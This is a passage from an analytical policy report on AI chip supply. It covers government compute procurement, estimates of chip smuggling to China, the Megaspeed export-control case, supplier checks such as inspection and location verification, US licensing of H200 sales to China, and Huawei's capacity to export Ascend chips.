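The Korean state's own purchase combines two of these methods, because a tender selects the cloud companies and NIPA then runs a pool.

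Direct awards to conglomerates could bring in the most chips for the least public money, because a conglomerate pays for its own GPUs, has engineers to run them and can often find the electricity. This works only in a country that has such companies, and it strengthens firms that are already strong. Dividing chips among several firms is more robust than Saudi Arabia's reliance on Humain, since a delay at Hyundai does not hold up Samsung.

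Subsidies suit a government that wants computing power in the country but doesn't want to run it. They are less effective at reaching people who cannot pay, so Japan also needs GENIAC.

Of the four arrangements, a pool is best for universities and start-ups, if someone checks how much of it they use. The Korean figures suggest that officials are better at allocating chips than at noticing when they are idle. India's hourly payments are a neater solution than NIPA's threat to take chips back, because the company supplying the chips loses money when they are idle and can look for another customer.

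Tenders should in theory give the best price, but they need several serious bidders. South Korea's computing centre attracted none in the first two rounds and one in the third. Tenders are also slow, which is a particular problem for AI chips. If a tender names a chip model and takes two years, the winner will install an old model. A government can avoid this by specifying the computing power it wants and letting the bidder choose the chip shortly before delivery.

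A country with strong companies and a limited budget would probably do best to let those companies order their own chips and spend public money subsidising hourly chip rental for everyone else. The state would then own few chips, so it would need contracts that guarantee its users a share of computing capacity when demand is high. Without them, cloud companies could give that capacity to the highest-paying customers.

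## Checking that chips stay with the approved user

A government approves a chip export based on who the buyer is and how it plans to use the chips, and the government can be wrong about either. The chips may leave the approved site for a company or country that could not have bought them. The buyer may resell them without a required licence. The buyer may have hidden owners, so that the wrong party controls the chips from the start, even if they never move. Or a customer that could not have bought the chips may use them remotely. Counting the chips on site can expose diversion and resale, but it won't reveal hidden owners or remote customers.

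### How many chips have reached China

Most of the public evidence concerns chips that physically went to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents there by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's computing power and seven and a half times what the United States authorised for G42 in November 2025.

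Epoch AI estimated the flow of diverted chips at two points, diversion and resale. For diversion, it added up the chips that indictments and press investigations alleged had left legitimate supply chains, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for exaggeration and undetected cases. For resale, it multiplied the number of sellers in China by the volume each handles, then added an allowance for chips that bypass those sellers.

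The same chip can appear in estimates of both diversion and resale, because it first leaves a supply chain and then turns up with a seller in China. In mid-2025 the Financial Times described more than $1 billion of chips on sale in China, many of them in servers made by the American company Supermicro. US prosecutors later accused Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, some of them in the same months. Epoch AI could not tell how many servers were in both accounts, so it averaged the two estimates instead of adding them, and gave more weight to diversion. The separate medians are 530,000 for diversion and 700,000 for resale.

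A reader can roughly reproduce the diversion estimate. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and between none and all of the 50,000 chips that Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, could not visibly account for. Taking the midpoints, and adding about 30,000 for the smaller cases:

> (0.75 × 141,000) + (0.5 × 111,000) + 30,000 = about 191,000 H100-equivalents

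Reducing this by a fifth for inaccurate reports leaves 153,000. The last step is to divide by the share of smuggling that comes to light:

- If 80 percent comes to light, the total is about 190,000.
- At 25 percent, Epoch AI's central assumption, it is about 610,000.
- At 10 percent, it is about 1.5 million.

Nearly all of the range comes from this one assumption, which is an educated guess. Epoch AI based it partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its main text gives the upper end as 80 percent, but a note gives it as 60 percent.

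The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases make up almost 90 percent of the alleged total, and no court has ruled on either. Fortune (2026) reported that Supermicro's cofounder Yih-Shyan Liaw, whom US authorities arrested in March 2026, has pleaded not guilty. The indictment explicitly alleges that $510 million of servers went to China, though other passages imply that at least half of the $2.5 billion did. The evidence is firmer in some smaller cases. One ended in a plea deal, and on that basis Epoch AI counts 1,776 H100s as probably having reached China.

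Other estimates support this, but they are not fully independent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000, and Epoch AI built its resale model on that work. CNAS (2025) also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The sellers' stock figures implied about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS considered them patchy and probably unreliable.

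Trade statistics provide a separate test. A September 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, but so might differences in how customs offices record goods that pass through a third country or territory. The figures may also include servers without AI chips.

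C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that investigates illicit trade, searched public records for individual chips instead of estimating a total. In Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026, it found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted GPUs, worth about $13.4 million, going through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China.

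These numbers are small. Fifty-six chips would fill seven servers, and the average shipment was worth $268,000, about the price of one eight-chip server. C4ADS says the findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume, because the government records cover only about six months and C4ADS counted only chips explicitly named in a document. A purchase record also doesn't always prove delivery. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) lists one purchase, for a medical AI platform at Peking University, only as "contract awarded", and the Nvidia product in it is networking equipment. The study is good evidence that restricted hardware reaches identifiable Chinese institutions, but it can't establish how much reaches them.

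### The Megaspeed case

Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed was the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, with imports of at least $4.6 billion. C4ADS dates these imports from 2022 to 2025, while *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) dates them from 2023 to November 2025. The later start is more plausible because the company took its present name only in March 2023. In a letter released by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), two senators wrote that Megaspeed had bought more than $4.8 billion of chips since June 2024.

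Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, a spin-off of a Chinese gaming business. Liang reports that it passed to Huang Le Limited in March 2023 and to a new Singapore company, Swiftdata, that November. Alice Huang, Megaspeed's managing director between those dates, also goes by Huang Le. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025 but has not explained what she did there after 2023. US officials say she was its chief executive in June 2025.

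C4ADS concludes that Megaspeed's ultimate owners "may have ties" to China. Nvidia had earlier said, according to Tom's Hardware, that Megaspeed had no shareholders in China and that its parent company was based elsewhere. Former US officials disagreed and argued that its links to China should have ruled out sales of restricted chips. Megaspeed's ownership matters even if every chip stayed in Malaysia, because a buyer with a Chinese ultimate parent needs a licence in any country.

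Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 GPUs. Nvidia counted equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites, leaving about 50,000, or 37 percent, unaccounted for. The missing chips might have gone to China, but they might also have been in storage or at a site that Nvidia did not visit. Epoch AI therefore estimates that between zero and 50,000 chips were diverted.

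The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments (2026). Commerce asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The two departments did not publish the inspectors' findings. Liang reports that Singapore's investigation is also continuing.

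On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List. One of the six belongs to the Chinese technology company Alibaba and had a financial arrangement with a Megaspeed subsidiary in Malaysia. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the seven companies were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS did not say a diversion had occurred.

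Congress became involved after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged a close personal relationship with Alice Huang, whom US intelligence officials reportedly suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. China denies this. Members of both parties wrote to the government in November. The Republican chair of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce requested briefings from Nvidia and the Commerce Department (*Chairman Guthrie Requests Briefings from Nvidia and Department of Commerce*). House Democrats asked whether Nvidia had influenced the department's investigation of Megaspeed (AsiaOne, *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation*, 2026).

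Their suspicion comes from a New York Times report based on unnamed officials. According to Public Trust Tracker's summary of the report in *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), Nvidia's general counsel contacted investigators in August 2025 and said that a senior Commerce official had given permission. The department replied that it had acted "strictly by the book".

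House investigators questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours on 1 December. Hanson (2026), in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*, compared his written statement to them with the one he gave the Senate two days later. He first stated that, "to the best of my knowledge", Megaspeed had not diverted any chips to China. His Senate statement instead said "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China", which would remain true even if investigators proved diversion.

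At the Senate hearing, Huang said he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them (Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*).

Nvidia's legal exposure depends largely on what it knew, or had strong reason to suspect, when it made each sale. Gioino (2026) reports in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that a Republican senator has therefore demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia. The Senate committee has also authorised a subpoena for the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

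| Claim | Who makes it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed posed a significant risk of diversion | BIS | Official finding, about risk only |
| Megaspeed diverted chips to China | Suspicion behind the US investigation | No public charges; Megaspeed denies wrongdoing |
| Megaspeed has Chinese owners | C4ADS, as a possibility | Not established |
| Nvidia broke export law | Suspicion among some members of Congress | A Justice Department official told Newsweek there was no evidence of wrongdoing |
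| Nvidia influenced the Commerce investigation | Unnamed officials, in the New York Times | Commerce denies acting improperly; Congress is investigating |

### The checks available to a supplier

| Check | Detects | Misses | Cost | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting owners and customers | Listed companies, Chinese parents, buyers with no real business | Undisclosed owners, changes after the sale | Staff time, repeated for as long as the supply lasts | Exporters must already apply the rules on parents and users |
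| On-site inspection | Missing chips, empty or fictitious sites | Moves after the visit, hidden owners, most remote customers | Travel and scarce officials | Needs the host's consent or a licence condition |
| Usage reports | Large customers, chips that do no work | False reports, customers behind front companies | Low for operators that already bill by the hour | Required of some recipients only |
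| Location verification | Chips that have moved or stopped answering | Hidden owners, remote customers | Free to Nvidia's customers; designers pay for development | Nvidia's policy for some buyers; a bill would make it law |

#### Vetting

Megaspeed changed owners twice in 2023, so a check that a supplier made in January would have been out of date by December. For this reason, C4ADS wants companies to treat compliance as a continuing duty. Some useful checks cost very little, such as visiting a company's registered address. When The Straits Times visited Swiftdata's in November 2026, it found an interior design firm. Swiftdata had moved its registration there only in April, so the visit reveals little about the earlier sales, but a supplier could make the same visit before each new delivery.

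A supplier also should not assume that the government has vetted the buyer. In a letter released by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), two senior Democrats alleged that the Commerce Department had approved sales to Chinese companies with no physical presence at their listed addresses. Because these sales were licensed, the allegation concerns poor vetting rather than smuggling.

The seller often has trouble vetting the final user. Nvidia sells to a server maker, which supplies a cloud company, which rents computing power to its own customers. Huang told senators that it was hard to know these users because "they're not my customers". The cloud company knows who pays the bills, so a contract should require it to check its customers and tell the supplier when a large customer changes.

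#### Inspection

An inspector does not need to count every chip. Given a list of serial numbers, the inspector can choose some at random and ask to see those servers. The chance of choosing at least one missing server is:

> 1 − (1 − share missing)^(number of servers checked)

If 37 percent of a company's servers were missing, as the Megaspeed figures might suggest, an inspector who checked ten would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If only 1 percent were missing, the inspector would have to check about 300 for a 95 percent chance. Inspections are therefore much better at catching large diversions than small ones. The method works only if the list of servers to check comes from the seller's records and covers every site, since an operator could leave missing servers off its own list.

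BIS has few people to do this work. In 2025 it had roughly a dozen export control officers abroad, with only one for Southeast Asia, based in Singapore. These officers also check machine tools, aircraft parts and every other controlled product. Their number may have risen since, because the administration has asked Congress for a larger budget.

Megaspeed's 136,000 GPUs alone would fill 17,000 eight-chip servers. If one officer checked a server every minute, a full count would take seven working weeks. By checking a random sample of servers instead, the same officer could inspect a large site in a day or two.

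The approved national projects are also few enough to inspect. The three largest published limits, for G42, Humain and Firebird's second phase, total 111,000 GB300s, or about 1,540 racks. Twelve officers would each have fewer than 130 racks to inspect. BIS's shortage of officers is more serious for small buyers, because a dozen officers cannot visit every company that might buy a single server, and some of the shipments C4ADS found were probably about that size.

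Nvidia also inspects its customers and says it will continue to do so after shipment. Its checks have not always been enough. According to a press account quoted by Epoch AI, a $120 million order through a Chinese broker was large enough to require an inspection by Nvidia staff. Epoch AI still lists the order's 2,400 chips among those allegedly diverted. A seller also has a reason not to inspect a good customer too closely, so a supplier government should not rely on the seller's inspections alone.

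#### Usage reports

A report on chips and customers is most useful when someone can check it against independent records, and electricity records are the best of these. Even at the 1.06 kilowatts per chip estimated earlier for an H100 with its share of cooling, 50,000 running GPUs would need 53 megawatts. An operator that reports 50,000 busy chips but buys enough power for only 10,000 would need to explain the difference. But power bills don't show who the customer is, so the supplier also needs billing records and the names of the customers' parent companies.

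The 2024 programme for approved data centres required reports every six months, but a company can rent out a cluster or train a model in less time than that. Monthly reports would add little work, because operators generally track usage for billing anyway. Confidentiality is the main difficulty, since a cloud company's customer list is valuable to its competitors. One solution is to send names only to the licensing authority and give the chip seller a yes or no.

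The November 2026 limit on renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies makes this information legally important. An operator close to the limit needs to know how much computing power each Chinese customer is using, even if nobody has asked it to report this.

#### Location verification

A server can help to prove where it is by answering a message from another computer at a known place. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The longest possible distance is therefore:

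> Distance in kilometres = round-trip time in milliseconds × 200 ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a computer in Kuala Lumpur within 2 milliseconds, it is no more than 200 kilometres away. A chip on Hainan, the nearest part of China, would be about 1,900 kilometres away and need at least 19 milliseconds. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location, because network congestion also causes delay. The chip must also authenticate its reply, or the reply could come from a different chip.

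In 2025, Nvidia introduced its version, a software tool called Fleet Intelligence. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it uses data from the servers and communication delays. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool so that they could verify their chips for BIS audits. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) notes that the tool is free for customers.

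The tool covers just over 100,000 GPUs, fewer than Megaspeed alone imported and about 3 percent of the Blackwells Nvidia had shipped by October 2025. The new requirement will raise that share, but as announced it does not cover hyperscalers, national champions that are not cloud companies, or firms that buy chips for their own use. Huang also told the Senate that some customers and countries might refuse the tool. A supplier government could overcome this by making location checks a condition of the licence.

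The Chip Security Act would replace a company policy with a legal duty. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a House version the same month. As introduced, it would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on controlled AI chips before export. Licence holders would have to report credible information that a chip had moved, gone to another user or shown signs of tampering. The department would also study stronger security mechanisms. Congress was still weighing tighter chip controls in early December 2026, and Hanson reports that some proposals could be added to the annual defence bill.

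A law requiring location verification would apply to AMD and other designers as well as Nvidia, and Nvidia could not win a sale by dropping the requirement. The main argument against such a law is that foreign buyers may distrust a chip that reports its location to an American company and fear that the company could also switch it off. Location verification does not require an off switch, so a supplier could reduce this fear by letting the buyer's experts inspect the software. Some buyers may still choose Chinese chips. That risk seems smaller for governments already seeking American approval, since G42 has accepted cryptographic tracking of its chips.

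## China as buyer and as seller

Until January 2026, China could get advanced American AI chips only through smuggling. Chinese companies can now buy some of them under licence, and Huawei has begun offering its own chips to customers abroad. So far Beijing has let in only a small part of what Washington approved, and Huawei's foreign business consists mostly of offers.

### The rule of January 2026

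After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security changed its licensing policy to match on 15 January 2026. It had previously presumed that it would deny such sales, but it now reviews applications case by case if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000, has memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and was on sale in the United States when the rule appeared. The H200, with a TPP of about 15,800, and AMD's MI325X both qualify.

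The policy covers only exports from the United States, so Nvidia has to bring the chips there from Taiwan first. An independent American laboratory then tests a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips are no faster than the application states. The laboratory must have no financial stake in the sale. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time, and an exporter that used it loses case-by-case review until it finds another.

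The BIS rule sets no payment to the US government, but this detour produces one, because eligible chips incur the January 2026 tariff of 25 percent when they enter the United States on their way to China (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). If customs officers valued the chips at their sale price, $2.4 billion of sales would yield about $600 million in tariffs.

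The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American customers' orders or take factory capacity away from them. It must also describe the buyer's physical security and customer-screening procedures. Military users and companies on the Entity List may not buy the chips or use them remotely. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must list the intended remote customers from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

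Under one licence condition, a cloud company that receives the chips may not share the weights of a model trained on them with anyone not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop a company such as Alibaba from publishing an open model trained on licensed H200s, although the rule does not mention open publication. BIS would have trouble enforcing the condition, because outsiders can rarely tell which chips a company used for training.

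### How the cap works

The cap on exports to China and Macau, half of what the exporter has shipped for use in the United States, counts from the product's launch. BIS makes the comparison in TPP, but for a single model a count of chips gives the same answer:

> Remaining allowance = 0.5 × chips shipped for US use − chips already exported to China and Macau

Suppose Nvidia has shipped 1 million H200s to American customers and 300,000 to China:

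> 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 300,000 = 200,000 H200s

The cap is 7.9 billion TPP, of which 3.2 billion remains. Selling another 100,000 H200s in the United States would raise the cap by 50,000 chips, but selling 100,000 GB300s there would not raise it, because the rule compares sales of the same product. The cap therefore almost stops growing once American customers move to newer chips, and a chip designed only for China would have a cap of zero.

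American companies asked to sell China 3.4 million chips in the first six months. Under the cap, they would have to sell 6.8 million chips of the same models in the United States. Nvidia sold 4.5 million AI chips of all kinds in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so the cap alone would probably have ruled out the full request.

### What Washington approved

On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released normally confidential licence records for December 2025 to May 2026. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls this the most detailed disclosure ever made under the export control law. BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 chips, about a quarter of the number requested, according to the Financial Times report summarised in Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports*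 (2026). If all were H200s, they would amount to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, ten times the authorisation for G42 in November 2025.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) identifies the buyers of 572,000 of the chips:

| Buyer | Nvidia | AMD | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance and a subsidiary | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
| Tencent and a subsidiary | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
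| Alibaba | 75,000 | – | 75,000 |
| DiDi (ride hailing) | – | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou (video) | – | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | – | 43,000 |
| BYD (cars) | 4,000 | – | 4,000 |
| Buyers not identified | – | – | 307,868 |
| Total | – | – | 879,868 |

The number 75,000 appears so often that BIS may have used it as a standard maximum for each pair of supplier and buyer. If so, a Chinese company could double its allowance by ordering from both Nvidia and AMD, as ByteDance and Tencent did. AMD accounts for just over half of the chips with a known buyer, a surprisingly large share for the smaller supplier.

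Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are all on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies, as Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) notes. BIS's rule excludes "military end users" as export law defines them and does not refer to the Pentagon's list, so the companies' presence on that list does not by itself mean BIS broke the rule. Still, the Pentagon and BIS have reached very different judgements about these companies. The committee also says that some of Nvidia's applications relied on possible fronts for smugglers.

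The BIS tables date from 11 May 2026 and mark the transactions "Approved, not shipped".

### What Beijing let in

Most of the chips that left the United States appear to have stopped in Hong Kong. Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were waiting there in early November because Beijing had not approved large imports (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so Washington would count these chips as delivered. But Beijing treats Hong Kong as a separate customs territory, so mainland companies cannot use the chips until officials let them across the border.

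China began issuing import licences case by case in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James 2026) reports that each company had to keep outside the mainland most of the chips the US allowed it to buy. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* points out that Hong Kong cannot power that many chips. Running 600,000 H200s would take about 640 megawatts, at the 1.06 kilowatts per H100 estimated earlier. Moving them to a Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia would hardly be easier, because BIS by default refuses to license sales to Chinese-owned buyers outside China.

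| Stage | Chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Requested by American companies | 3.4 million | Official records to May 2026 |
| Approved by BIS | 879,868 | Official records to May 2026 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | Two unnamed people, November 2026 |
| Total that Beijing might admit | Fewer than 200,000 | Press report, July 2026 |
| Received on the mainland | About 10,000 each for several internet companies | One unnamed person, November 2026 |

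The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with the others. BIS approved at least 300,000 AMD chips, so no more than about 580,000 of its approvals to May can have been for Nvidia. Six hundred thousand H200s in storage would exceed that number, so some would have needed later approvals. AsiaOne reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At the H100's estimated price of $22,000–30,000, that is only 80,000 to 109,000 chips. Nvidia may have sold the rest in earlier quarters, or dealers may be holding chips that no Chinese company has paid for. The Hong Kong figure may also be too high.

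On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had none in its forecast. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia can afford the halt, since the licensed Chinese sales made up about 2 percent of the $107.6 billion in data centre revenue it reported for the quarter.

Beijing wants to reduce its dependence on American technology. In July, officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models, but wanted them to use Chinese chips first to run models. This division makes sense for China because Chinese chips are furthest behind in training.

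Chinese companies would buy more chips if they could. By the end of October, sellers on the unofficial market in mainland China were asking over 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier. That is about $112,000 per chip, around four times what an H100 costs elsewhere. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with US export limits, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. If Nvidia delivers them, the order will be worth far more than the licensed H200 trade so far.

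### Huawei's offers abroad

Huawei is trying to sell or rent out its Ascend chips on several continents, but few of these efforts have gone beyond talks:

| Place | Offer | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Ascend 910C chips for a $494 million national AI project | Under evaluation in September, quantity unknown |
| Egypt | An AI data centre for the government | Huawei competing for the contract |
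| Latin America | Ascend chips in the region | Huawei considering it in June |
| Gulf states | No specific offer reported | No confirmed delivery |
| Southern China, for customers abroad | A $150 million cluster of Ascend 950DT chips | Running since mid-November |
| Huawei's cloud customers outside China | Rented Ascend 950 computing | On sale since 30 November |

Malaysia is the most important test of China as a seller of AI chips to foreign governments. Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project* says that if Malaysia chose Huawei, it would be the first foreign government known to pick Chinese accelerators over American ones. If that is right, Huawei had no confirmed sale of this kind before September. State-linked Telekom Malaysia manages the project, which is meant to keep sensitive government data in the country. No supplier had won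 the contract when *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* (Wang, 2026) was published. American officials had warned governments in 2025 not to buy this hardware. Since then, BIS has begun to require licences for American chips going to Malaysia, which may make Huawei's offer more attractive.

Сизов (2026) reports in *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США* that Huawei's bid in Egypt led the Trump administration to prepare a rival offer. Egypt may therefore get better terms from Washington even if it never buys an Ascend chip. Huawei's plans for Latin America are vaguer. Patrick (2026), in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*, reported interest but no contract.

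The export cluster in southern China is real but small. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) puts its cost at 1 billion yuan, or $150 million. Epoch AI assumes that an Ascend 950DT costs about $20,000, so the whole budget would buy at most 7,500 chips. Each has about half the 8-bit speed of an H100, so the cluster has no more than about 3,800 H100-equivalents, or 4 percent of what the United States authorised for G42.

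### Could Huawei replace American supply?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips would equal 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents. Both totals are based on total processing performance (TPP), a measure that favours Nvidia's newer chips. At 8-bit precision, Huawei's output would be about 6 percent of Nvidia's if all of Nvidia's chips were GB300s, and a lower percentage once the faster Rubin chips are included.

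The Gulf agreements show what this means for a foreign buyer:

- To match the 35,000 GB300s authorised for G42, Huawei would have to supply about 174,000 Ascend 950s, or a tenth of the computing power it makes in a year.
- To match the 500,000 chips a year that the Emirates were reportedly promised, it would need 2.5 million Ascend 950s, far more than its entire production.
- Malaysia's project is within reach. At $20,000 per chip, its whole budget would buy fewer than 25,000, or under 2 percent of Huawei's output.

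Huawei could therefore equip several modest national projects at once, but not a Gulf campus.

Any chip China exports is one that a Chinese company cannot use. The 3.4 million American chips requested for Chinese buyers have nearly four times the computing power that Huawei makes in a year. Some buyers probably asked for more than they needed, but even half that number would exceed Huawei's production. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* expects the shortage to worsen as demand grows. It estimates that China's factories could not match the computing power of 3 million H200s in a single year until at least 2028. It also claims that a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei at less than half of Nvidia's output. This looks wrong unless the increase starts from a much smaller base, since a hundred times Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 production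 would be almost four times what Nvidia makes this year.

High-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory beside an AI processor, limits Huawei's production most. Epoch AI expects about 430,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips to use memory that the company stockpiled from South Korea's Samsung or smuggled in 2025, and another 80,000 to use newly smuggled memory. A third of this year's production therefore depends on foreign memory that Huawei may not be able to replace. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if it had only Chinese memory.

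Huawei has partly worked around the shortage by making half of its 2026 chips a version called the 950PR, which uses slower, more plentiful memory. It suits the first stage of running a model, when the chip processes the user's request. The 950DT, which has faster memory, may be good value for generating long answers, where memory speed often matters more than calculation speed. Under Epoch AI's price assumptions, a dollar buys the same memory speed from Huawei as from Nvidia. A government that mainly wants to run existing models might reasonably consider Huawei's Ascend chips, provided its engineers can work with their less mature software.

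### Horinger and Colossus 2

Huawei's own data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia gives a rough check on these estimates. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Horinger had 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the Chinese site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, which implies about 1.2 million for Colossus 2. Horinger has slightly less computing power than the 35,000 GB300s authorised for G42.

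The comparison is better evidence about training than about exports. A company that wants to train the largest models benefits from having its chips in one place, but Huawei could export to ten countries without owning a large site. The comparison also captures only one point in Horinger's fast expansion. The site had 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 and 41,000 in May 2026, then almost doubled by August, and Epoch AI projects 104,000 by the end of December. Growth should then slow, with 141,000 projected for early 2028.

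The computing equipment at Horinger, which uses Huawei's older 910B and 910C chips, needs 170 megawatts, so each megawatt provides about 480 H100-equivalents. A megawatt of GB300s provides about 1,200, even with cooling included. Huawei's newer chips may do better, but a foreign buyer short of electricity would lose much of the saving from a cheaper Chinese chip.

### Rented computing and open models

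Huawei's export capacity is small, and Epoch AI's estimates suggest it will stay small compared with Nvidia's for several years. One counterargument is that the number of exported chips understates Chinese competition. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei nearly doubled its production in a year and plans to release its next chip, the Ascend 960, in 2027. Foreign customers can also rent Huawei's chips through its cloud service instead of importing them. TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) describes this service, which Huawei says can sustain a training run for 40 days and recover from a failure within 10 minutes.

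Renting suits a start-up that wants cheap computing and does not mind where the chips are. Malaysia's project is a poor fit for renting if the chips are in China, because the government wants its data to stay in Malaysia. Rented chips also come from the same limited production as exported ones.

China also competes through open models, whose weights anyone can download. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that efficient open models are gaining users and that popular ones have begun to run on Chinese chips. A ministry that adopts a Chinese open model no longer needs an American AI company, and it needs fewer chips if the model is efficient. But it still needs some chips, and the same model can run on Nvidia's. Open models can therefore spread Chinese AI much faster than Huawei can make chips, without reducing a country's dependence on American hardware.

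China may also restrict what it sells. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of which involve computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers installing restricted models on computers abroad, but not using them through a website, an app or a programming interface. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that, until the final list takes effect, exporters must register sales of the listed technologies in advance.

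Customers who only use a Chinese model online would notice little. A government that hires Huawei to build a cluster at home could need Beijing's permission, depending on how the final text defines cluster technology. Before signing, it should ask which party must obtain permission and what happens to its payments if Beijing refuses.

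## Comparing national supplies with the world total

Whether a chip agreement is large depends on how much computing power the rest of the world has at the time. The 35,000 GB300s that the United States authorised for G42 in November 2025 come to about 88,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than the largest AI data centre in the world had in August 2024, a Google site that Epoch AI puts at 80,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI finds that the largest site's capacity has doubled every seven months since then. By early November 2026 the largest site, Colossus 2, had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

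### Estimating the world total

Chip companies do not consistently publish how many chips they sell, so any world total is an estimate. Epoch AI's public database, *AI Chip Sales*, covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, the largest designers. For Nvidia and AMD, Epoch AI divides reported revenue among chip models, then divides each model's revenue by its price to estimate the number sold. For example, $40 billion in revenue from a $40,000 chip implies sales of a million chips. For the other designers, Epoch AI relies more on analysts and press reports. It then converts every model to H100-equivalents and adds up the sales since 2022.

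The total counts chips that are ready to install, so some of them are not yet running. It also includes chips that owners have since retired, but this matters little because most of the stock is less than two years old. However, it leaves out chips from smaller designers and all chips sold before 2022.

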